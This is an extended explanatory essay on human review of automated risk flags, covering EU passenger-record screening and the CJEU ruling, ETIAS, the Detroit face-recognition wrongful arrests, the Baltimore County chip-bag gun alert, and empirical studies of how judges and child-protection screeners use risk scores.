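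In response to alerts about people, officers found the right passenger and acted 12,819 times. They made 1,556 arrests, carried out 5,408 open checks and refused entry 458 times. In most of the other cases they established where someone was or kept a covert watch. Such arrests are close to the best use of an advisory flag, because the person was already wanted for reasons independent of the flag and the software only identified which plane they were on.

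The success of database matching is very weak evidence that patterns work, as they led to fewer than 2% of German cases. The government's answer does not show how many pattern hits reviewers passed on or whether any led to an arrest. That information would matter most for judging whether software can identify unknown criminals by how they travel.

The German unit seems to have enough staff to review cases meaningfully. With 100 posts, it handles roughly eleven cases per post each working day. Some staff do other work, including handling more than 7,000 search requests a year, but the workload is still far lighter than that of a clerk approving hundreds of alerts an hour.

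### The limits the court set

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the national law implementing the directive, and the case reached the CJEU. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court found that the directive seriously interferes with privacy by subjecting everyone who flies to continuous, untargeted surveillance. It nevertheless upheld the directive, reading many of its provisions narrowly to make it compatible with fundamental rights.

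The court held that the high number of false matches did not make the system unsuitable, because the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But the court said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on whether the human review works properly. It then set out what that review requires, in more detail than most laws on automated decisions do.

Reviewers need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. They may pass a hit on only if they find something that could support a reasonable suspicion. They must also check for discriminatory results and document their work, and governments must give the units enough staff and equipment. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer.

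The same standard is enough to put someone on the US terrorist watchlist, but under the European ruling a reviewer must meet it before even asking the police to look more closely at someone.

The patterns must take into account evidence of innocence as well as guilt. For example, a man who always takes a slow and expensive route through one city may do so to visit a daughter there. The court also banned patterns that put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or religion, even if the patterns are worded neutrally.

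The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. One reason was that a reviewer who can't find out why the software picked a passenger has nothing to check, which could make the review "redundant". The Dutch benefit reviewers had much the same difficulty, because they did not know why the model had selected a claim. The ban does not clearly cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because it no longer changes its own criteria. But if nobody can explain the model's results, the court's concern about opacity applies equally.

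The court also ruled that governments may compare bookings only with databases of people and objects that are wanted or under alert, and only to fight terrorism and serious crime with some objective link to air travel. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the court cut the period for keeping most passengers' data from five years to six months. Germany, at least, appears to apply this limit. In 2025 it automatically deleted 585.5 million records at the six-month mark.

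The CJEU held that a country may not process passenger data on all flights within the EU unless it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must have good reason to select particular routes or airports. Germany says it selects flights within the EU by assessing their risk, yet by the end of 2025 its selection included every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones. That doesn't seem very selective, though a serious enough threat might justify it.

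### What the ruling left open

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the court had upheld the directive at all. If most matches are wrong, it is reasonable to doubt that searching everyone's bookings is strictly necessary. The best reply is that a wrong match does the passenger very little harm if a reviewer discards it within minutes, whereas a missed kidnapper may do a great deal. The strength of that reply depends on how many wrong matches get past the reviewer, for which there is no published figure.

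A separate commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court never said how many false matches would be too many. It accepted five in six, and might also have accepted nineteen in twenty, provided that people checked every match. Without a limit, a government can broaden its patterns and rely on reviewers to catch the false matches, even though this leaves them less time for each case.

Passengers also have trouble finding out that they were flagged. The court said a person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria during their own procedure. The Verfassungsblog commentary infers from this a duty to notify people after a confirmed match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require. Notifying a passenger would be easy after an open check,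 but telling someone while they are under covert observation would defeat its purpose.

Governments have been slow to adapt. In March 2025, nearly three years after the judgment, the EDPB's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) was still setting out the limits national laws had to meet. The European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page says that an evaluation of the directive is under way. The Commission's 2020 review found that every country required manual review of matches, but that four had not properly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria.

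### Travel permission under ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply a similar process to visitors who don't need a visa. They will have to apply online before traveling, and the consequence is more serious because they cannot board without an authorization. VisasNews (2026) reported that, according to the EU's official portal, the system was expected to start in the last quarter of 2026.

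The software checks each application against EU and international databases, a special watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds nothing, it issues the authorization automatically. If it reports a hit, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether the matching data belong to the applicant. A confirmed hit goes to officials in a member country, who decide the case and can ask for documents or an interview.

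How much those officials can decide depends on the hit. A risk indicator is advisory by law, since the officials may not automatically refuse anyone because of it and must assess each person individually. But if an alert bars the applicant from entry, they must refuse. Their review can then correct a mistaken identity but not a bad alert. An airline employee who finds a passenger on the American No Fly List is limited in the same way.

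Unlike most passengers flagged through booking data, applicants refused under ETIAS receive a notice with the grounds for refusal and can appeal in the country that refused them. Automation works mainly in the traveler's favor, because the software can approve an application on its own but can't reject one.

### Human involvement in Britain and California

Britain and California have both tried to define what human involvement stops a decision from counting as automated. Suppose a loan officer looks at an applicant's low score for twenty seconds and clicks "refuse". The officer has the power to approve the loan but has never done so for anyone with such a score.

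| Rule | Test | Probable result for this loan |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | The score is itself an automated decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Was there "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision? | Automated, though the Act leaves room for argument |
| California's privacy regulations | Did a person understand the output, analyze it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision? | Automated, because the officer analyzed nothing |

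The British Act does not say what makes human involvement meaningful, but it requires anyone judging the question to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. That should count against a review by an officer who sees only a score. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The flexibility may be useful, since reviewing a loan differs from reviewing a job application, but until regulators or courts fill in the details, a company has a lot of room to declare its own reviewers' involvement meaningful.

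The Act also loosened the British rules on decisions made without human involvement, which had copied Article 22's general ban and three exceptions. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, so it is uncertain whether they would treat a British scoring company as making a decision when a lender relies on its score.

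California's test for human review is more concrete. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements cover competence, evidence and authority, but not time, the fourth element of meaningful review. A company could give a well-trained reviewer full authority but only ninety seconds per case, though it would have to argue that ninety seconds was enough to analyze the information.

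A tool whose output gets human review that meets the test is exempt from California's rules on automated decisions. This gives businesses a reason to invest in real review, but also to exaggerate it on paper. The rules would not have helped Sergio Ramirez much, because California's privacy law largely exempts credit reporting that federal law already covers.

None of the three tests measures how often the reviewer disagrees with the software. The SCHUFA ruling comes closest, because it rested on how often banks followed the score. Disagreement is an imperfect measure, since a reviewer could reject flags at random and look independent. Still, if a loan officer has reviewed a thousand applicants with low scores and never approved one, that record is better evidence about the process than any job description.

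### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the new text, a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the change before it takes effect.

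At present a bank that wants to use this exception has to show that automation is *necessary* for the contract, and a critic can object that bank managers approved loans for generations without it. The Commission's wording would remove that objection. There is a fair argument for the change, since online lenders make huge numbers of small decisions, customers like quick answers, and a tired employee is not always kinder or more accurate than a formula. An openly automated refusal that the customer can contest may also be better than a nominal human review that exists only to avoid Article 22.

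But the exception would then cover a very large share of consumer credit, and people would depend almost entirely on remedies available after the decision. They could still ask for a human to review it, and the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings would still help them find out what went wrong. However, customers have to exercise these rights themselves, and someone refused a €10 phone contract will usually just try another company, which may well buy its scores from the same place.

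## Police alerts meant only as leads: face matches and camera gun detection

Under the European ruling on air passengers, a reviewer must find grounds for suspicion before passing a software match to the police. American police departments that use face recognition generally accept a rule with a similar aim, that a match is only an investigative lead and officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. In Detroit, a report that led to a wrongful arrest carried this rule in capital letters, partly in red.

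### How a face search produces a suspect

A search starts with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photos in a database, such as driver's licenses or mug shots, and lists the closest candidates. It usually gives each candidate a confidence score.

A face search ranks people by resemblance, so someone comes first even when the culprit is not in the database. If the database covers five million people and the software gives a high score to one innocent person in a million, a search will return about five innocent lookalikes. If the culprit is also in the database and scores highly, he is one of about six strong candidates. Otherwise, all the strong candidates are innocent. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who look like him.

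Errors are more likely when the probe image is dark or blurry, or when the face is turned away or partly covered. In tests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2019, false positive rates also differed by a factor of up to 100 between people from different countries, and were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces. Newer software may do better, but those tests used good photographs, and security footage is usually of lower quality.

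The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union helped file for a Detroit-area man named Robert Williams, quotes James Craig, the city's former police chief, on the face recognition software his department used. By his rough estimate, it would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He was there for two minutes, wore a baseball cap and never looked straight at a camera. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. Details of what the police did next come mainly from Williams's complaint, and Detroit settled the case without admitting liability.

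The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the video for a face search by the Michigan State Police. Their report named Williams, based on the photo from an expired driver's license. The state also had a newer license photo of him, but it had not come up as a likely match. The report gave no confidence score and left out the other candidates. It included a warning that the result was "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest".

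A second detective took over in May. He tried to show photos to people who had been in the store, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. In July he turned to a Shinola security consultant, who had not been in the store during the theft and had only watched the video.

The detective showed her six photos, including Williams's current license photo. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had found a match. While both detectives stood beside her, she compared the photos with a still from the video that she had brought and picked Williams.

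The detective requested an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition had come back with a "hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams, but he did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. No supervisor in the detective's chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping office with no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and then a magistrate also approved it without receiving the video.

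In September 2019 Detroit barred face searches in nonviolent theft cases. But the warrant from August stayed in force, and on January 9, 2020, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail. When investigators showed him the still, he held it next to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours.

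Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but nobody had asked him for an alibi. Craig later called the investigation "clearly sloppy". The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

### Why the lineup added nothing

The detective had a computer match and a witness who also picked out Williams, but the witness's choice depended on the match. The software had searched a huge collection of photos for a face like the one in the video. The detective then showed the witness six faces, including Williams's, and asked which looked like the one in the video. She would probably have picked him whether he was the thief or merely resembled him.

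This was weak evidence, as the likelihood ratio shows. If a witness is almost as likely to choose an innocent lookalike as the real culprit, the ratio is close to 1 and her choice barely changes the odds. An eyewitness would do somewhat better, because she might remember the thief's height or something about his face that the camera missed. The consultant could only repeat the software's comparison by eye, using a newer photo.

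EFF, a digital rights group, makes the same objection to putting a face match straight into a lineup. The ACLU of Michigan calls the result a "rigged lineup" and says one led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved face recognition (*Facial Recognition* page). One of those arrests was Michael Oliver's. Police stopped him on his way to work in July 2019 and jailed him for more than two days over a snatched phone, after a detective ran a face recognition search on a distorted still from the victim's video (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary of *Oliver v. City of Detroit*).

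Investigators can test whether evidence is independent of a match by asking whether it would probably have come out differently if the match were wrong. Phone location data, an alibi or a fingerprint would pass this test. In the Williams case, police had a license plate linked to a man they suspected of the Shinola theft and several others. The plate had no connection to Williams, but the warrant request left this evidence out.

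### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit changed its policies after police wrongfully arrested another person, Porcha Woodruff, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The settlement with Williams made the new rules enforceable in court. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and many of them directly address what went wrong in Williams's case.

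| Williams's case | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| The still was dark and blurry | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list any flaws in their report |
| The match was to an expired license | The report must give the dates of the matched photo and of any others of the same person in the database |
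| Police built the lineup on the match alone | A supervisor must first make sure there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect |
| The witness had seen only the video and knew about the match | Witnesses must have seen the culprit in person, and officers may not tell them about the search |
| The lead detective stood beside the witness | An officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect must run the lineup |
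| An unqualified sergeant approved the warrant request | Two commanding officers must approve in writing |

The most important rule is that a face match and a lineup identification are not enough for an arrest without "additional independent reliable evidence". When officers request a warrant for a person named in the examiners' report, they must attach the report so the magistrate can see how poor the image was.

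Two examiners and a supervisor also have to sign off on each match. This helps catch bad likenesses, but three people comparing the same two pictures can't tell a culprit from someone who looks just like him. The main safeguard against misidentification therefore has to be the requirement for outside evidence.

The ACLU considers any police use of face recognition deeply problematic, but its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls Detroit's rules the best in the country for departments that insist on using it. The rules bind only Detroit. EFF obtained records showing that about 580 agencies and subdivisions have desktop access to the same Michigan photo system.

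The settlement includes some checks on whether the rules are working. Detroit had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face matches between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The audit clause does not require the city to tell the people arrested. The police department must also report weekly how many searches it ran, for which crimes, and how many produced leads. These figures could show that officers are using the tool less, but not how often a lead points to the wrong person.

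The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and Detroit cannot weaken the protections before then. After that, the city's police board could approve looser rules.

### Arrests in other cities

According to Fortune (2025), a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people with no evidence beyond a face match, contrary to local standards. In most of the cases, officers had failed to check basic facts such as alibis. Some ignored evidence that contradicted the match, including DNA.

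Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four in St. Louis, was one of the people arrested. A detective built a case against him from one of the software's results, although Gatlin had no apparent connection to the crime scene and no history of violence. He went to jail and took more than two years to clear his name, according to the copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database.

The ACLU of Georgia lists at least 14 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of a face match. The true number is probably higher, because few departments keep records of their searches and people often don't learn that a search led to their arrest. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that in 2024 the Post obtained records from departments in 15 states covering more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition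 over four years. These two figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because neither covers all cases and they don't come from the same set.

Secrecy also keeps judges from catching mistakes. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free the wrongly convicted, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who leave the face search out of a warrant request are hiding the unreliable step in the investigation. She added that companies and private investigators often share their own face search results with police. A store's match may then reach a detective as a witness tip, without the warning a police examiner would have attached.

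### The case for the tool

Police have a good reason to want face searches. If nobody recognizes the robber in a clear video of a robbery, the video may not help police identify him without a face search. The search gives a detective a list of candidates. The detective can then check where each one was during the robbery, and may be able to rule out the innocent ones without their ever knowing they were considered.

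Face recognition has helped in serious cases. In June 2018 a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, and refused to give his name. Police identified him by comparing his photo with a state database. They had already arrested him at the scene, so a wrong match would have delayed the identification but would not have put an innocent man in jail. Because this was a very safe use of the technology, it is a less convincing argument for using it to find unknown suspects.

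Detroit defends its program by saying that the Williams and Oliver cases involved thefts from before its policy, and that it now searches only for the most violent crimes and has a second analyst check each match. Limiting searches to violent crime makes a correct match more valuable, but it also makes a mistaken arrest worse, because someone accused of armed robbery may stay in jail much longer than Williams did.

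Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the Post's findings mainly show poor police work. This is largely right about Detroit, where a detective who followed the printed warning would have cleared Williams with a few phone calls. But the software did match an innocent man, and once the police had a name in a stalled case, they looked for someone to confirm it instead of looking for reasons to doubt it.

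### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

Detroit police ignored the warning that accompanied the flag. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police came even though human reviewers had correctly rejected a flag within two minutes.

The county's schools use software from Omnilert that scans security camera footage for objects that look like guns. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's staff review possible detections first and forward some to the school system, where safety officials either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police.

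Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. The other alerts weren't all simple errors, since some were for replica guns or objects worth a closer look, but anyone who treats an alert as a confirmed gun will nearly always be wrong.

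On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside the school with friends after football practice. The software flagged him, reportedly because of how his hand was positioned and moving and how the object reflected light. According to a lawsuit he and three other students later filed, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the alert.

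### Where the cancellation got lost

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a liaison from the county police had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

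The principal was one of 15 people who received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. She was not supposed to act on it; the school system says administrators get alerts only for awareness. According to the inspector general's account, reported by the Baltimore Banner, she opened the alert from a text message, watched the video, enlarged the image and tried to contact the safety staff. By the same account, the cancellation came as a separate text, which a user looking closely at the image on a phone could easily miss. She said she noticed it only after police told her that the grounds were clear.

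Accounts of her role differ. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, that she overrode the cancellation. Her letter to families, which Stevens quotes, mentions the cancellation before her call to the officer, which could suggest that she knew of it when she called. But she wrote the letter afterward, so it doesn't contradict what she told the inspector general.

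Her call also changed what the police were responding to. The alert was closed in Omnilert's system, but the patrol officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like something a person saw. Police who get a watchlist alert during a traffic stop at least receive a number to call, but the school system's timeline doesn't show the school's officer or the precinct checking whether the Omnilert alert was still active. The police department's own liaison had helped cancel the alert, but news of the cancellation did not reach the officers on their way to the school.

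According to the lawsuit, the officers drew their guns, made Allen and his three friends kneel, and handcuffed and searched them without first looking at the picture they had of Allen. The students' lawyer says one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

### Making a cancellation stick

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They claim that the schools used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That seems too strong, because there was a procedure and the people in charge of it made the right decision. However, the procedure did not prevent someone outside it from restarting the response.

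The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Training may help, but the county says it had already trained them before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because there were no attendance records.

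Changes to the alert itself would depend less on memory. If the original link had opened to an image with a large "canceled" label over it, the principal would have been much less likely to miss the cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its *Omnilert* page that cancellations be recorded automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These steps would add seconds to the response to a real gun, a small drawback if the check is automatic.

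The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, on the grounds that it detects objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather was not persuaded, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That question concerns the principal's decision, which the finding about the software does not cover. The software could also make more mistakes with some people than others even without using race, because lighting and skin tone could affect how well it distinguishes an object from a hand.

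Omnilert apologized for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, which is why the system sends anything that could be a gun to people for review. A student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. If Omnilert responds by making the software more sensitive, schools will receive more false alerts, and each cancellation will need to reach everyone who saw the alert.

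## Experiments on what people do with a risk score

Safety officials in Baltimore County rejected a false gun alert within two minutes, while a Detroit detective with a false face match looked for someone to confirm it. Cases like these can't show which response is more common or what makes a reviewer good at catching mistakes. To find out, researchers have studied what members of the public, judges, child-protection workers and university admissions officers do when they see a score.

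As with the banks that used SCHUFA's scores, the main difficulty is telling whether people deferred to a score or independently agreed with it. The most informative studies therefore compare similar cases in which people saw different scores, or in which only some people saw a score.

### Early studies of the public and of judges

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. They paid participants more for accurate predictions and showed some of them a risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the score alone.

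The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effects differed by race. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on these experiments, reports that participants also became more averse to risk. This matters because judges must also consider the defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) warned that a score might make people focus on reducing risk at the expense of other values, which could make decisions worse even as predictions improved.

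These participants had no legal training and little information beyond what the software used, which gave the software an advantage. Judges know much more about a case and are accountable for the result.

Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent felony offenders statewide in July 2002 and recommended those with the lowest scores for "diversion", meaning probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who were about equally risky. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

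So the score did influence judges. But fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety.

Judges could ignore the recommendation without penalty, because the usual sentence still complied with the state's guidelines. They also had a reason to ignore it in many cases. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. These judges were partly pursuing a different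 goal, so not every departure from the score should be counted as a mistake.

Judges were also more likely to use this freedom to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The study found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but it did find one in the courts where the score seemed to matter most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Kentucky, where judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) notes that individual judges vary widely in how they use these tools, and averages can hide that variation.

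### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving screeners at its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for most reported families. The score estimated how likely the children were to be reported again or removed from home. The screeners decided whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the software labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

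The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the inputs, often by reading them as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Deliberately showing screeners false scores for real children would be unethical, so the error offered a rare test of how they respond to wrong scores. Using data on 11,802 referrals, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the scores screeners saw and the actions they took.

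| What the screener saw | Was it right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All labeled cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label was a mistake | 57% |

Screeners were good at noticing danger that the score had missed. When they investigated families whose scores of 11 to 15 were too low, more than half of the investigations led to services, compared with 15% for other families in that range. Screeners also took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71%.

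Screeners were less good at dismissing false alarms. They investigated 57% of the families labeled by mistake, only nine percentage points below the rate for all labeled families. At lower scores, they didn't clearly distinguish families whose scores were too high from those whose scores were correct. False positives come from scores that are too high, so the study supports human review of risk flags less strongly than its title suggests. But some of the mislabeled families may have needed a visit anyway, since screeners investigated about 45% of all referrals.

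### What the screeners had

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners did so well, but their explanation is convincing. The screeners had the information from the call, which the score did not take into account. They could also read a family's history in the county's records, so when the software counted past reports as zero, they could still find the real number. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and they had the time and authority to disagree with it.

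The participants recruited online had almost none of this, and the Dutch benefit reviewers had the files but not the reason for each selection.

Experience may be the hardest of these advantages to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to find tumors without AI fell by about 6% after several months of working with it. Even if an agency kept the same rules and access to records, its reviewers could slowly become less able to use them.

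The effect of the screeners' judgment on racial disparities is less clear. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the same county that found a 20% gap between Black and white children's investigation rates for the algorithm alone, and a 9% gap once workers used their own judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool and found no clear change in racial disparities. Both results can be true, because the workers may have offset a bias that the tool would otherwise have introduced.

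### A randomized trial in Colorado

A fault in a tool can show whether people catch its errors, but not whether the tool leaves children better off. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a risk score does so in a randomized trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

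The score summarized a family's history with social services and used nothing from the new report. The team heard the new allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Workers did not have to use it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where they could.

When a score was available for a family, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of possible harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by a modest 0.05 standard deviations, but the number of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60%. The teams did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate families with high scores.

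Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by changing what the teams discussed, even if workers didn't follow it. The teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody more often, and they more often compared the current report with past events. A high score might prompt a worker to ask whether something had changed at home, or to notice that an investigator had visited the family only last month and that another visit would add little.

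The teams did seem to choose better. When a score was available, the families they decided not to investigate were at less risk, and the rate at which investigators found existing injuries rose by about five percentage points, from 6%. The teams also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm to them, although only 170 of the children in the trial were Black.

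This is the best evidence so far that a score can help people without making the decision for them, but it isn't conclusive. The result for the combined index only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers hadn't planned in advance to analyze the worst 1%. Most US child-protection agencies investigate a larger share of reports than the one in this trial. A second trial with the same design would be very valuable.

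### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues studied university admissions, where the score predicts success instead of danger. They built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. During the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective US university, officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, for each of 19,545 applications. Neither model was known to be worse, so the researchers did not deliberately put any applicant at a disadvantage.

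If officers deferred to the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the officers happened to see the higher score. On average, seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university had no score cutoff for admission.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, but the data are consistent with somewhat more influence than that. Only about 4% of the applicants with two different scores got in, and the margin of error includes an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. About 45% of the disagreements between the scores were a single step on a ten-point scale, which even a fairly deferential officer might ignore.

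Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. This would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict admissions, but the study interprets it as a sign that the scores mattered to officers.

### Too much deference or too little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They point out that the Virginia judges used their scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if people grew lazier with practice. In one laboratory study they review, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the tool's advice.

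Their main evidence is the first randomized trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Giving the judge the score did not significantly change how often decisions proved too harsh or too lenient. But Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge. An analysis of the same trial also found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judge's decisions made without it. The judge may therefore have been right to give the tool little weight, and a better tool might have had more influence.

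The review also cites a combined analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

Bengio and colleagues find that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. In a randomized experiment, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Lee and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

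These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. In a trial, a judge's overall results can stay the same even if the judge follows some bad advice, as long as good advice offsets it in other cases. The labeling experiment directly measured what people did with wrong answers, which is closer to what a falsely flagged person would want to know.

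The tasks also differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Distrust of algorithms is more common when the task is to predict human behavior, where everyone makes mistakes and a single visible error can damage a tool's reputation. Face matching and gun detection are diagnostic tasks, but judging whether a chatbot user will attack someone is a prediction. People might therefore defer less to a tool there, although fear of missing an attacker could make them defer more.

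People also tend to rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complex, and the labeling experiment shows that even a little extra effort can keep them from correcting a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). After many requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A reviewer who clears alerts all day is in a similar position.

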